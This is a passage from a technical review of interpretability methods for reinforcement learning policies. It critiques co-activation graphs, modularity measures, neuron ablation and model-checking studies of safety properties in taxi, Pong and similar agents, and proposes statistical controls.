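The cleaning robot's two properties are the risk of running out of battery, which has a probability of 0.6, and the risk of moving to the wrong room, which has a probability of 0.02. The two graphs had modularities of 0.37 and 0.35, their communities overlapped by 95%, and they ranked the input features in the same order. Gross and Spieker don't give the number of states in either set, and they didn't split the states into critical and ordinary ones.

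The robot drains its battery in 60% of runs, so it is hardly safe. The reward function may be partly responsible, since it rewards charging only when the battery is almost empty. The results are also weaker evidence about the network than they seem, because both sets of states come from the same policy starting in the same state and may consist mostly of the same states. If so, a high overlap and an identical ranking would be expected. The difference of 0.02 in modularity would then show how much modularity can vary when the states have hardly changed, and it is as large as the difference between the taxi's critical and ordinary states.

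### What the pruning checks establish

A high rank in a correlation graph doesn't show that the policy uses a feature, so Gross and Spieker cut the outgoing connections of the top-ranked taxi features and ran the model checker again. This is the strongest part of the study because it intervenes on the network and measures the effect as an exact probability. Cutting the connections from the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs lowered the probability of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25. Cutting those from the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of completed jobs lowered the probability of finishing one job to zero.

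The 0.25 probably arises because the pruned policy drives to the same place every time, which is right in one case out of four. The paper instead says that the policy now picks one of the four destinations at random, but a deterministic policy can't do that. Cutting all of a feature's connections has the same effect as setting the feature to zero, so the pruned network always receives the destination (0, 0). If one of the four places has those coordinates, the taxi may go there.

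The same equivalence creates a problem for the one-job check. The number of completed jobs is zero until the first drop-off, so replacing it with zero can't change any decision during the first job. Its high rank for that job is therefore untested. Gross and Spieker point out that the passenger's starting location is irrelevant to the first job because it is always the same. The destination doesn't vary during the first job either, so their argument also applies to it.

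Together, the two checks suggest that removing fuel caused the fall to zero. The policy that had lost the destination and the job count must still have finished the first job at least a quarter of the time, because a taxi can't finish two jobs without finishing one. The one-job check removed the job count and half of the destination, but it also removed fuel.

Even so, the taxi may have failed for some reason other than missing information about its fuel. Setting the fuel input to zero signals an empty tank in every state. An empty tank ends the episode, so the network never had to choose an action with that input during training. The taxi might keep returning to the fuel station, or the unfamiliar input might disrupt its choices in some other way. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing. Replacing the true fuel level with another level that the taxi often has would be a fairer test.

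A feature that never changes within a set has no defined correlation with anything, so it shouldn't rank highly there. The most likely explanation is that the 12 one-job states include the moment just after the drop-off, when the job count changes to 1 and a new passenger may bring a new destination. Many neurons would change at that moment, so their correlations with the job count and the destination would rest on a single step. The policy has already finished the job by then, so nothing it does in that state affects the property. Fuel could rank highly because it falls steadily as the taxi drives, and so correlates with any neuron whose activation drifts in one direction over the trip.

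The study also lacks a comparison with low-ranked features. A taxi policy probably needs most of its inputs, and cutting the taxi's own coordinates might be just as harmful as cutting the destination. But in their earlier work on pruning, Gross and Spieker cut the passenger's x-coordinate from a taxi policy and it still finished two jobs with probability 1, so not every feature is essential. They had no feature ranking to compare this result with. The taxi's ten distinct features make 120 possible sets of three, and there are only a few hundred reachable states, so a researcher could cut each set and see whether the top-ranked one does more damage than most.

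These checks support the claim that the two-job policy uses the destination, the job count or both. Gross and Spieker ran no pruning checks when they compared critical and ordinary states. The checks they did run pruned only input features, so nobody has tested whether the top neuron in layer 4 affects any action.

### Modularity and the number of states

Modularity ignores the overall strength of the correlations, so a higher value doesn't by itself show stronger interactions. The difference might reflect something about critical states, but it might also come from the number of states compared. In both taxi comparisons, the smaller set of states has the higher modularity, and some correlation between neurons is inevitable when the set is small.

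Over n states, at most n − 1 neurons can be mutually uncorrelated, because their correlation matrix has a rank of at most n − 1. With 12 states, the limit is 11 of the network's 2,048 neurons. If all 2,048 vary across those states, the root-mean-square correlation between pairs is at least 0.30, whatever the neurons compute. With 184 states, the minimum is 0.07. These minimums are almost the same as the typical chance error of a correlation between independent signals, about 1/√(n − 1).

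Such correlations can also create communities. Suppose that the neurons are unrelated, that their activations are normally distributed, and that whoever builds the graph deletes negative correlations. Now choose an arbitrary pattern of activation over the states, and put the neurons that correlate positively with it in one community and the rest in another. The expected modularity of this meaningless division is half the average size of a chance correlation:

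| States | Most neurons that can be mutually uncorrelated | Typical chance correlation | Mod of the arbitrary division | Reported Mod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 22 | 21 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 184 | 183 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 206 | 205 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Louvain algorithm searches for a good division instead of taking an arbitrary one, so it would give a higher modularity. Real neurons share inputs and are far from independent, so subtracting these numbers from the reported values would not give the "true" modularity. But the modularity of the arbitrary division falls by 0.06 between 22 and 184 states, three times the reported difference of 0.02. It falls by 0.09 between 12 and 206 states, about twice the reported 0.04.

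The model checker found every state, so the two modularities are exact for this policy. But they are not enough to show that the difference arises because the states are critical, since other groups of 22 states from the same policy might also give 0.25. The limit of n − 1 still applies when the set is complete. If anything, the problem is worse than the table shows, because neighbouring states on a route differ by one coordinate and a unit of fuel, so 12 of them vary less than 12 independent states would.

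The graph of all 206 two-job states (22 critical and 184 ordinary) gives another reason for doubt. Its modularity is 0.25, the same as for the critical states alone. If being critical raised modularity, the combined value should be close to 0.23, because 89% of the states are ordinary.

Set size doesn't explain this result either, because the largest set has a higher modularity than the 184 ordinary states. Pooling may add correlations, because two neurons that are both more active in critical states will correlate over the pooled set even if they are unrelated within each group. Rounding also makes the size of the difference uncertain, since values reported as 0.25 and 0.23 could differ by anything from 0.01 to 0.03.

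Neuroscientists have met a similar problem in graphs of brain activity. In *Statistical network analysis for functional MRI*, Ginestet, Fournel and Simmons (2014) examined a claim, based on comparing long and short recording windows, that brain networks contain modules within modules. In simulated graphs of 112 nodes, the number of modules rose when they removed edges or rewired them at random. Shorter windows had lower average correlations, so they could have produced the additional modules without any change in brain organisation. The effect may run in a different direction in a taxi policy, where small sets tend to inflate correlations. Still, when two groups of graphs differ in average edge weight, their modularities may mainly reflect that difference. Ginestet and colleagues recommend reporting the average weight before comparing anything else, but Gross and Spieker don't report it.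 *The Effect of Aging on Resting State Connectivity of Predefined Networks*, a study of brain scans, also describes modularity as particularly sensitive to scan length.

### The top neurons

The top-ranked neuron is in layer 4 for critical states and in layer 3 for ordinary ones. Gross and Spieker treat this as an insight into how the network processes the two kinds of state, but it compares only two neurons. If the ranking were random, the top neurons of two graphs would be in different layers three times out of four.

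The highest-ranked neurons also differ little in measured importance. Gross and Spieker plot the top 50 for each set, coloured by importance on a scale from about 0.8 to 1. With chance correlations of around 0.2 in the critical set, small errors could easily change which neuron ranks first.

The top 50 neurons differ between critical and ordinary states, though Gross and Spieker don't count how many appear in both lists. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 2,048 neurons would share about one, so a count well above one would show that the rankings have something in common. To show that the critical list is unusual, researchers would need to compare the lists from two random groups of 22 ordinary states. If those lists also largely differ, the difference between critical and ordinary states isn't evidence that the critical list is unusual.

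The suggestion about layer 2 is even harder to assess, because Gross and Spieker give no averages for the layers. None of the four top neurons in the taxi experiments is in layer 2. Even a high average PageRank wouldn't show where the network makes its decision. That would require changing the activations in one layer at a time and observing the actions.

Another weakness of the feature rankings is that they depend on which features vary among the states. For example, whether a passenger is on board can correlate with many neurons in the 22 critical states if it varies among them, but not in the ordinary states if nearly all of them have the same value. A difference in rank may therefore reflect which states the threshold selected rather than how the network treats them. A table of the 22 states would settle this.

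### The overlap between communities

The 93% overlap may be the most informative result, because the critical and ordinary sets share no states. If chance correlations determined the communities, they should differ considerably between the two sets. The high overlap suggests that the same neurons vary together in both kinds of state, perhaps because they receive the same features through the same weights.

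The strength of this evidence depends on the overlap measure, which Gross and Spieker don't define. If they counted pairs of neurons, chance agreement could make the 93% figure high. If they counted neurons that stay in the same community, about 140 of the 2,048 neurons would have changed community, and the result would also depend on how they matched communities between the graphs.

One comparison suggests that the remaining 7% might be more than noise. The communities of the 12-state graph overlap by 97% with those of the 206-state graph, even though the 12-state graph should be the least reliable of the four. If chance correlations alone caused the mismatches, this comparison should have had the lower overlap. The evidence is weak because the 12 states are probably among the 206, and a single run of the Louvain algorithm can move some neurons by chance. Still, it is the study's best evidence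 that critical states might differ from ordinary ones in how neurons group together.

### Controls that would decide the matter

Gross and Spieker report no repeated training runs, no shuffled labels and no comparison between sets of equal size. All three are feasible with a network this small.

The simplest control is to draw 22 of the 184 ordinary states at random, build their graph, record its modularity, and repeat this many times. If 0.25 is typical of these graphs, there is no evidence that critical states raise modularity. If 0.25 is higher than nearly all of the recorded values, set size doesn't explain it. The random groups should also resemble the critical group in other ways. For example, if the critical states all come from the last few moves of a trip, short stretches of other trips would be a better match than 22 ordinary states from all over the grid.

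Shuffling the critical and ordinary labels would extend the comparison to the overlap, the lists of top neurons and the feature rankings. Twenty shuffles can be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that if the real labels give a more extreme result than all twenty, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks have the same flaw, because they find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

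Another useful control would therefore be a taxi network with random weights, run on the same 206 states and graphed the same way. Its neurons would also correlate, because they receive the same coordinates and the same falling fuel level. If its communities also overlapped by 93%, the overlap would come from the inputs and the network's layout, not from anything the policy learned.

The choice of null model also needs care. When MacMahon and Garlaschelli shuffled each share's daily price changes separately, the remaining correlations matched the theory for pure noise. Shuffling each neuron's activations this way would also destroy the correlations that come from shared inputs, so almost any real network would differ significantly from the null model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* reports significant communities under two common null models, even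 in matrices designed only to preserve each node's total correlation. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it leaves the activations unchanged.

None of these controls can show whether the result holds for other policies. That requires training the taxi several times from different random starting weights. If there were no real difference, five policies would all have higher modularity in critical states than in ordinary sets of the same size about one time in 32 by chance. Graphs of this kind can reproduce poorly across samples, as Masuda and colleagues describe for networks of psychiatric symptoms. Neuron 300 in one policy has no counterpart in another, so comparisons between policies would have to use modularity, overlap or the ranking of input features.

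Researchers could measure overlap with adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance. *Comparison of IVA and GIG-ICA in Brain Functional Network Estimation* uses it to compare the modules found in repeated brain scans. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two random halves of the ordinary states. If that is also 93%, critical states differ from ordinary states no more than ordinary states differ from each other.

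It would also help to compare average activations, which Gross and Spieker don't report. Masuda and colleagues note that, in genetics, comparing correlations in healthy and diseased groups often reveals differences that comparing levels of gene activity would miss. But averages would reveal any neuron that switches on in critical states, and both graphs can miss such a neuron.

To connect the results with safety, the states need a different label. The same 206 states could be sorted by the risk of running out of fuel after each possible action, using the categories of Rieder and colleagues. The taxi's existing model is enough to calculate this risk. Perhaps few of the 22 states with large Q-value gaps involve any danger.

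These demands may seem excessive for a first attempt, and *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. Gross and Spieker succeeded by that standard: they adapted a method from image classifiers to policies, worked out where the labels should come from, and published their code. But they also write that their pruning results confirm that the method correctly identifies safety-relevant neurons. The evidence partly supports this for a few input features in one policy, but there is no such evidence yet for hidden neurons in critical states.

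### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study or any further work that builds co-activation graphs for reinforcement learning policies. Gross and Spieker planned to extend the method to several agents acting together and to use it for safe pruning. Gross's 2026 audits use the same model-checking software but explain policies through their inputs.

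Some of these audits include checks that the taxi study lacked. In a study of a policy that manages a hospital's stock of blood platelets, Gross removes each input feature in turn and recalculates the probability of running out within 200 steps. This shows which features are essential and which make little difference. Gross also replaces one action with another and recalculates the risks of shortage and of overfilling the store, which directly measures the effect of changing a decision.

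The sepsis study adds a way to compare groups of states. Gross labels each state in the Markov chain with the input feature that most influences the action there. The model checker can then calculate how likely a patient is to pass through states in which, for example, the previous dose has the most influence. With a second label for critical states, the same calculation could show whether the most influential features differ between critical and ordinary states.

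## Experiments that remove neurons and connections

Correlations between neurons can't show whether any of them affects the policy's actions, so researchers also remove neurons or connections and observe what changes. They have usually removed the part in every state, which measures how much the policy depends on it overall. A neuron that matters only when fuel is low can look unimportant in such a test if the taxi is seldom low on fuel.

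### Blocks of neurons in three control tasks

When Meyes, Schneider and Meisen wrote *How Do You Act?* (2020), they knew of no earlier work that used ablation to interpret deep reinforcement learning agents. They took the idea from neuroscience and damaged their agents on purpose to see what went wrong. They trained one agent for each of three simulated tasks: swinging up a hanging pole on a cart and keeping it upright, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and only balancing a pole on a cart. The network that picks the action has 400 neurons in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second.

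*Which neurons matter in safety-critical states?* held a block of neighbouring neurons at zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along the layer ten neurons at a time. It repeated this with blocks of 5% to 90% of the layer.

| Task | Blocks removed from layer 1 | Blocks removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, swing-up | return falls slowly as blocks grow | return falls sharply even for small blocks |
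| Pendulum, swing-up | return falls slowly as blocks grow | little effect up to a third of the layer |
| Cart and pole, balance | little effect up to half of the layer | return falls sharply even for small blocks |

Some removals did no harm, and in the swing-up tasks a few raised the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the harmless blocks were unused or had backups elsewhere, and that where the return rose, some of the removed neurons may have been competing with others. With dozens of positions tried for each block size, some of the higher returns may also be due to chance, especially if the starting position varied between runs.

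They also infer from the table that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles the cart. Three networks, one per task, are weak evidence for this. Training on the same task again from different starting weights might move the sensitivity from one layer to the other, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other networks. The blocks are also arbitrary, because neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order and neighbours are no more related than any other group.

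In the cart-and-pole swing-up task, removing either neurons 100 to 119 or neurons 270 to 289 from the first layer made the agent fail, while removing most other blocks of 20 made little difference. The two harmful removals also changed how strongly the remaining neurons correlated with the agent's actions, and Meyes and colleagues conclude that the original pattern of correlations is important for the task. But an agent that drops the pole spends the rest of the episode in states that the intact agent rarely or never visits, and this alone would change the correlations.

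Their plots of a layer's activity over time, which place similar activation patterns close together, are more informative. One damaged agent strayed slightly from the intact agent's path at the start of the swing-up and left it completely soon after starting to steady the pole. Another balanced the pole briefly, dropped it, and let it spin until the end. The plots show when the failure happened, which the total return can't, but not whether the missing neurons were needed to steady the pole or whether small errors during the swing-up had already made it too hard to steady.

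### Pruning followed by model checking

The return also says little about safety. Gross and Spieker replaced it with the probability of a safety property in a method they call VERINTER, short for "verify and interpret". It has five steps:

1. Build the induced Markov chain of the trained policy and compute the probability m of the property with Storm.
2. Set some of the network's weights to zero.
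3. Build a new chain from the initial state, with the pruned network choosing every action.
4. Compute the probability again, giving m̂.
5. Compare m̂ with m.

The third step is needed because pruning can lead the policy into states that weren't in the first chain. In Gross's four-state example, pruning that switches the action in state 0 from a0 to a1 would raise the risk from 0.14 to 0.68. If pruning changes only what the policy would do in states it never reaches, the chain and the risk stay the same.

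Gross and Spieker tested the method on policies trained by deep Q-learning in five small environments. In each, they cut all the connections from one input feature:

| Environment | Event | Removed feature | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | finishes two jobs | passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | crosses the road | px0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | falls | px1 | 0 | 0 |
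| Avoidance | avoids collisions | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | avoids bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 1 |

(They label the Crazy Climber event "no fall", but a probability of zero fits their description of the policy only if it refers to falling.)

The large drop is in Avoidance, where the agent has to dodge moving obstacles. If x is the agent's horizontal position, as seems likely, pruning removes the policy's information about where the agent is relative to the obstacles. The table reports only one feature per environment, so it doesn't show whether x matters more than the other features.

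Small changes are harder to interpret because the probability covers whole runs, so a state that the policy rarely reaches has little effect on it. If the Freeway policy met a certain dangerous situation in 1% of its crossings, a removal that made that situation fatal every time would lower the probability of a safe crossing by at most 0.01, which is the drop in the table. A slight loss of skill in all situations could cause the same drop.

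They also pruned individual weights in the taxi network's input layer. Removing the smallest weights first preserved the safety figures for longer than removing weights at random, which they repeated ten times. A weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance because its effect also depends on its input. A weight of 0.1 on a fuel level of 10 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a yes-or-no feature whose value is 1.

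To compare layers, they pruned one layer at a time and measured the probabilities of finishing two jobs and of picking up a passenger before visiting the fuel station. No layer was consistently more sensitive than the others. The probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly when about 42% of the first layer was pruned, and they suggest that pruning might improve safety. However, the unpruned taxi already finished two jobs with probability 1, so the rise can only have been a partial recovery from damage caused by lighter pruning.

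These experiments removed connections and input features, not individual hidden neurons. But the procedure works with any kind of pruning, and cutting all of a hidden neuron's outgoing connections has the same effect as fixing its activation at zero. The taxi network has 2,048 hidden neurons, so testing each one would require 2,048 new chains.

### Pong agents with a handful of active neurons

A network with only a few active neurons is easier to study one neuron at a time. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such networks by freezing the layers that process the game screen at their random starting weights and training only the later layers with PPO. The first trained layer usually had 64 neurons. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average activation was above 0.01.

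In Pong, these agents used between 1 and 11 of the 64 neurons, while agents trained in full used nearly all of them. The low number of active neurons is therefore a result of the frozen layers, and a policy trained in the usual way would be harder to examine.

Norton then set all the active neurons to zero, and every Pong agent's score dropped to −21. With the whole layer at or near zero, the rest of the network receives almost the same input on every screen, so it picks the same action nearly every time and can't win. The result confirms that information about the screen has to pass through the layer, but it can't show what any one neuron contributes. The opposite test, holding the inactive neurons at zero, is more useful. One agent with three active neurons scored +15.2, and it still scored +14.8 with the other 61 held at zero.

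In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, always pressing "up" earns 21 to 22 points, about 65% of the best score. Norton counts two of the partly frozen Freeway agents as having a genuine bottleneck because removing their active neurons cut their scores to zero. But these agents had scored only 20.8 and 21.2, no better than always pressing "up". When Norton instead removed the active neurons in the next layer of the first agent, it scored 22.4. The neurons in the earlier layer may have supplied only a constant push towards "up". Replacing them with their average activations would test this, because it would keep a constant push and remove everything else.

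Removing neurons or connections also can't reveal much about an agent that already has the lowest possible score. Norton argues that the bottleneck forms before the agent learns to play, because removing the active neurons after 5 million training steps gave a score of −21. But at that point, two of the three agents scored −21 with all their neurons in place.

### Neuron 54

One Pong agent had three active neurons (42, 47 and 54). Norton measured how well each one separates the agent's actions with a Fisher ratio, which compares how much the neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. A ratio near zero means that the neuron's activation alone is almost useless for predicting the agent's action.

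| Neuron | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Removing neuron 54 nevertheless cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. If the agent still reached 21 points in every game, its opponent's score rose from 1.6 to 13.6 points per game.

Norton's explanation is that neuron 54 encodes value. The network outputs both action scores and an estimate of the future reward from the current state. PPO uses this estimate during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The same three neurons have to serve both outputs.

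That may explain why training produced the neuron, but not why the agent lost points without it. During the test games, the agent always took the action with the highest score and didn't use the value estimate, so an error in the estimate couldn't change its moves. The agent must have lost points because removing neuron 54 changed the action scores.

The measurements don't single out neuron 54 as a value neuron either, since neuron 42 has almost the same correlation with the value estimate. Together the three neurons predict the estimate almost perfectly (R² = 0.993), but this is expected because nearly everything the value output receives comes through them. The same argument applies to the action scores.

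A neuron can be essential to the choice of action and still have a Fisher ratio of zero. Suppose the agent moves up whenever the first of two neurons exceeds the second by more than 1:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Action | Action with second neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stay | stay |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | up | up |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | stay | up |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | up | up |

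The second neuron averages 1.5 for both actions, so its Fisher ratio is zero, while the first neuron's is about 0.89. But removing the second neuron causes a wrong move in the third row, because it carries a background signal that the network has to subtract from the first neuron to choose the right action. If that background were the ball's distance from the paddle, for example, it might well correlate with the value estimate too.

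Neuron 54 could work like this, or it could supply a roughly constant amount that keeps the action scores in balance. Fixing it at its average would help distinguish the two, since that should do little harm if only the constant amount matters. Removing neuron 42 or 47 would also be informative, but Norton reports no such test. The average score also doesn't show whether the agent made worse moves throughout the game or only just before a miss.

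### Verified explanations in 2026

In three studies published in 2026, Gross used the COOL-MC software to compute exact probabilities for such questions, but intervened on inputs and actions rather than hidden neurons.

| Policy | Safety figure | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | patient survives: 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Platelet stocks | store runs out within 200 steps: 2.9% | about 3 in 10 billion |
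| Bridge maintenance | a bridge fails within 20 years: 3.55% | 0 |

The perfect result for sepsis is largely due to the training. Gross first taught the network to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, then continued with PPO while software replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. In the trained policy, removing the feature that records fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other feature. The shuffling test also ranked this feature first in most states.

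In the platelet study, Gross found that removing the amounts of the freshest stock from the network's inputs had the largest effects. Removing the number of units with five days left raised the risk of running out by 1,048%, from 2.9% to about 33%. Removing the number with four days left raised it to about 28%. Removing information about the oldest stock had the largest effect on the risk of overfilling the store, raising it by 37%. The network therefore relies on different inputs for different safety properties, and there is no reason to expect a single ranking of its neurons to hold for every property either.

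The direction of the first result is odd because removing the input gives the network the same signal as having no fresh stock, which should make it order more, not less. The network may have ordered more than the store could hold. In the bridge study, the simulator replaces an unavailable action with the first available one. If the platelet software does the same, an oversized order might become no order. The 33% would then partly reflect how the simulator handles impossible orders.

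Gross also changed the policy's actions in only some states. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. Replacing these orders with orders of 6 units changed the risk of running out from 2.9% to 2.87%, so the size of the order hardly matters for safety in those states. This experiment changed the policy's output, so it provides no evidence about the neurons, but it shows that the software can change the policy only in chosen states and recompute the risk.

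The bridge study comes closest to comparing states by danger. Gross selected states in which one bridge was in serious condition or worse and the other two in fair condition or better. For each group, the average size of the gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to each of its seven inputs. When bridge 1 was in danger, its condition ranked first. When bridge 2 was in danger, bridge 1's condition still ranked first and bridge 2's ranked third. When bridge 3 was in danger, the two inputs that track time ranked highest and bridge 3's condition ranked sixth.

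This suggests that the policy may neglect bridge 3 when it most needs repair, but a gradient doesn't show whether any repair decision would change. Separately, Gross reduced the number of levels used to describe the condition of bridge 1 from ten to three, and the failure probability stayed at about 3.54%, even though this input had the largest gradient of the three conditions. One could test the suspected neglect directly by hiding the condition of bridge 3 only in the 1,796 states where that bridge is in danger, then recomputing the failure probability.

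### Removing a neuron only in critical states

The same design works for hidden neurons. Let π(s) be the action of the intact policy in state s, and π′(s) the action of the same network with one neuron ablated. Two mixed policies then separate the neuron's roles:

π_crit(s) = π′(s) if s is critical, and π(s) otherwise
π_ord(s) = π(s) if s is critical, and π′(s) otherwise

Each policy still assigns one action to every state, so a model checker can handle it like any other. A researcher would compute the risk of a violation for the intact policy, both mixed policies and the fully ablated one.

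Suppose a taxi starts in an ordinary state and can take a direct route or a detour. The direct route leads to a low-fuel state with probability 0.1, and the detour does so with probability 0.5. Otherwise the taxi arrives safely. The low-fuel state is critical: the taxi runs out of fuel with probability 0.02 if it heads for the fuel station and 0.5 if it drives on. The intact policy takes the direct route and heads for the fuel station if fuel is low, so its risk of running out is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

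| Ablating the neuron changes the action in | Risk if ablated only in critical states | Risk if ablated only in ordinary states | Risk if ablated everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ordinary state | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| the critical state | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| both states | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

Ablating the neuron in the first row makes the taxi five times as likely to run out of fuel, although the neuron has no effect on what the taxi does when fuel is low. It keeps the taxi out of danger in the first place. A researcher who ablated neurons in every state would find that this one matters for safety and could easily mistake it for a neuron that handles emergencies.

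In the last row, the two separate ablations add 0.048 and 0.008 to the risk, or 0.056 in total, but ablating the neuron everywhere adds 0.248. The detour brings the taxi into the critical state five times as often, and there it now makes the worse choice. A standard identity, known as the performance difference lemma, separates these effects:

risk(π′) − risk(π) = Σₛ N(s) · [risk(s, π′(s)) − risk(s, π(s))]

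Here N(s) is the expected number of times that the ablated policy visits s, and risk(s, a) is the risk of taking action a in s and following the intact policy afterwards. The bracketed term is the risk added by the immediate change of action. It is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.008 in the ordinary state and 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 in the critical state. The ablated taxi visits the ordinary state once and the critical state 0.5 times on average, so the total increase in risk is 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.248. If it visited the critical state only 0.1 times on average, as the intact policy does, the increase would be 0.056. The remaining 0.192 comes from visiting the critical state more often.

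Looking at the brackets separately also solves the problem with rare states. A neuron that prevents disaster in a state the taxi reaches once in a thousand trips has little effect on the total risk, but its bracket for that state is large.

In a real experiment, the rule for critical states has to cover every state in the model, because an ablated policy may reach states that the intact policy never does. The rule of Rieder and colleagues, which is based on the risk of each action, suits a question about safety better than a gap in Q-values does. The replacement value should be the same in both conditions, or the comparison will partly reflect the choice of constants. Backup neurons can still hide an effect. Shuffling the labels would again show how large a difference to expect by chance.

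The experiment is feasible for small models. The bridge policy also has 2,048 hidden neurons, so two mixed policies per neuron means 4,096 chains. Building and checking the original chain took Gross 51 seconds, and at that speed all 4,096 would take about 58 hours. Some chains with altered inputs took 30 to 42 minutes, however, and at that speed the experiment would take three to four months. It can be shortened by first checking whether each ablation changes any action in the states that the intact policy reaches. If it changes none, the chain is identical to the original and doesn't need to be recomputed.

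### Large environments and policies with memory

Model checking requires a model of the environment, and the number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Building only the states that a policy reaches can shrink the model, but the reduction varies. For platelets, it reduced 1,684,220 states to 5,209. For sepsis, the trained policy still reached all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045. Ablation can also change the size of the chain. When Gross fed the bridge policy a false position in the budget cycle, the number of reachable states ranged from 18,218 to 27,210, depending on the position.

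Checking a single decision doesn't require a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues describe tools that check whether the network picks a forbidden action anywhere in a region of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to a given one. Other tools map the whole set of inputs that lead to such an action. A researcher could use these tools to compare the intact and ablated networks over a region of dangerous states. The comparison would show the immediate change in action but not its later consequences.

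Even for these checks, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, computing an exact map of the unsafe inputs took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method took 0.3 seconds and covered about 90% of those inputs.

For a game like Pong, simulation is the practical choice. Norton's averages come from 50 to 100 games, which is enough to detect a loss of 12 points but not a rare accident. It would help to start the runs in critical states, much as Grushin and colleagues replayed games from saved moments. In the taxi example, ablating a neuron that matters only in the low-fuel state raises the risk of failure over a whole trip from 0.002 to 0.05. Twenty whole trips with the neuron ablated would produce one failure on average, while twenty runs from the low-fuel state would produce about ten. The intact policy would average fewer than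 one failure in twenty runs from that state. These runs don't measure how often the policy gets into the low-fuel state, so the researcher would have to estimate that separately.

Policies with memory are harder to analyze. A recurrent network passes some of its activations on to its next decision, so it can act differently in the same state depending on what happened before. The Markov chain therefore has to include the contents of the memory. If the memory has 64 neurons and each has only two distinguishable levels, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Marzari and colleagues explain that the main difficulty is working out which of these can occur. Methods that include impossible combinations may report failures that could never happen. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state as extra features, which works with existing software but increases the number of states.

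Memory can also carry the effects of an ablation from critical states into ordinary ones. If a researcher ablates a neuron in one critical state, the altered activations pass into the memory and can affect decisions long after the taxi has refuelled. One way to prevent this is to run an intact copy of the network alongside the ablated one. The intact copy updates the memory at every step, and the ablated copy is used only to pick the action in critical states.

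## Experiments that train policies to form modules

Because backup neurons can hide the effect of an ablation, some researchers train policies whose neurons form separate groups. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this with small navigation policies in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. Each resulting module controlled movement along one axis of a grid. Soligo et al. did not look for a module for dangerous states and did not report one. The training that made the policies easier to interpret also made them rely less on the positions of obstacles.

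### Clusters in ordinary networks

A structural module is a group of neurons joined to each other by strong weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether such groups form without special training. They turned image classifiers into graphs, using the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the edge weight. They split each graph into 12 clusters and measured, roughly, the share of edge weight that runs between clusters. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured again.

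In pruned networks trained on handwritten digits, about 74% of the weight was on connections between clusters, against 77% in shuffled copies. The share was lower in each of the five networks than in any of its shuffled copies, so the effect is reliable but small. Training with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all weights, reversed the effect. After pruning, 84% of the weight in these networks was on connections between clusters, against only 23% in the shuffled copies, probably because very sparse random networks split into easily separated pieces. Having few connections between clusters is therefore weak evidence that a sparse network has modules, unless it has been compared with shuffled copies.

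Filan and colleagues also tested where clusters come from. In a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines, the share of crossing weight was 66%, compared with 61% for lines alone and 74% for digits alone. It should have been lower than both if different clusters handled different kinds of input. Tasks that required separate calculations on the same input had a clearer effect. When networks had to add two digits shown side by side, their crossing weight was 6 percentage points below that of the shuffled copies. The difference was 1 point when both digits were the same and the network only had to name them. Critical and ordinary states are different kinds of input, so these results give little reason to expect that training alone will separate them, although the results come only from image classifiers.

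Strong connections within a cluster don't show that it does a separate job. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed clusters from image classifiers and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters were more important than the random groups, but the typical cluster often wasn't. Removing a cluster also didn't tend to harm some image classes more than others. Clusters based on weights did about as well in these tests as clusters based on correlations between activations. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network can have moderately high structural modularity but almost no functional modularity, meaning its groups of neurons hardly specialise.

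### Penalising long connections

In a brain, a long connection uses more energy and space than a short one. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced a similar penalty when training artificial networks. They gave every neuron a position and added to the training objective, for each connection, its length times the absolute value of its weight. They also let neurons in the same layer swap places if that lowered the penalty.

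One of their networks had to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, and it split into two unconnected parts, one per formula. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%.

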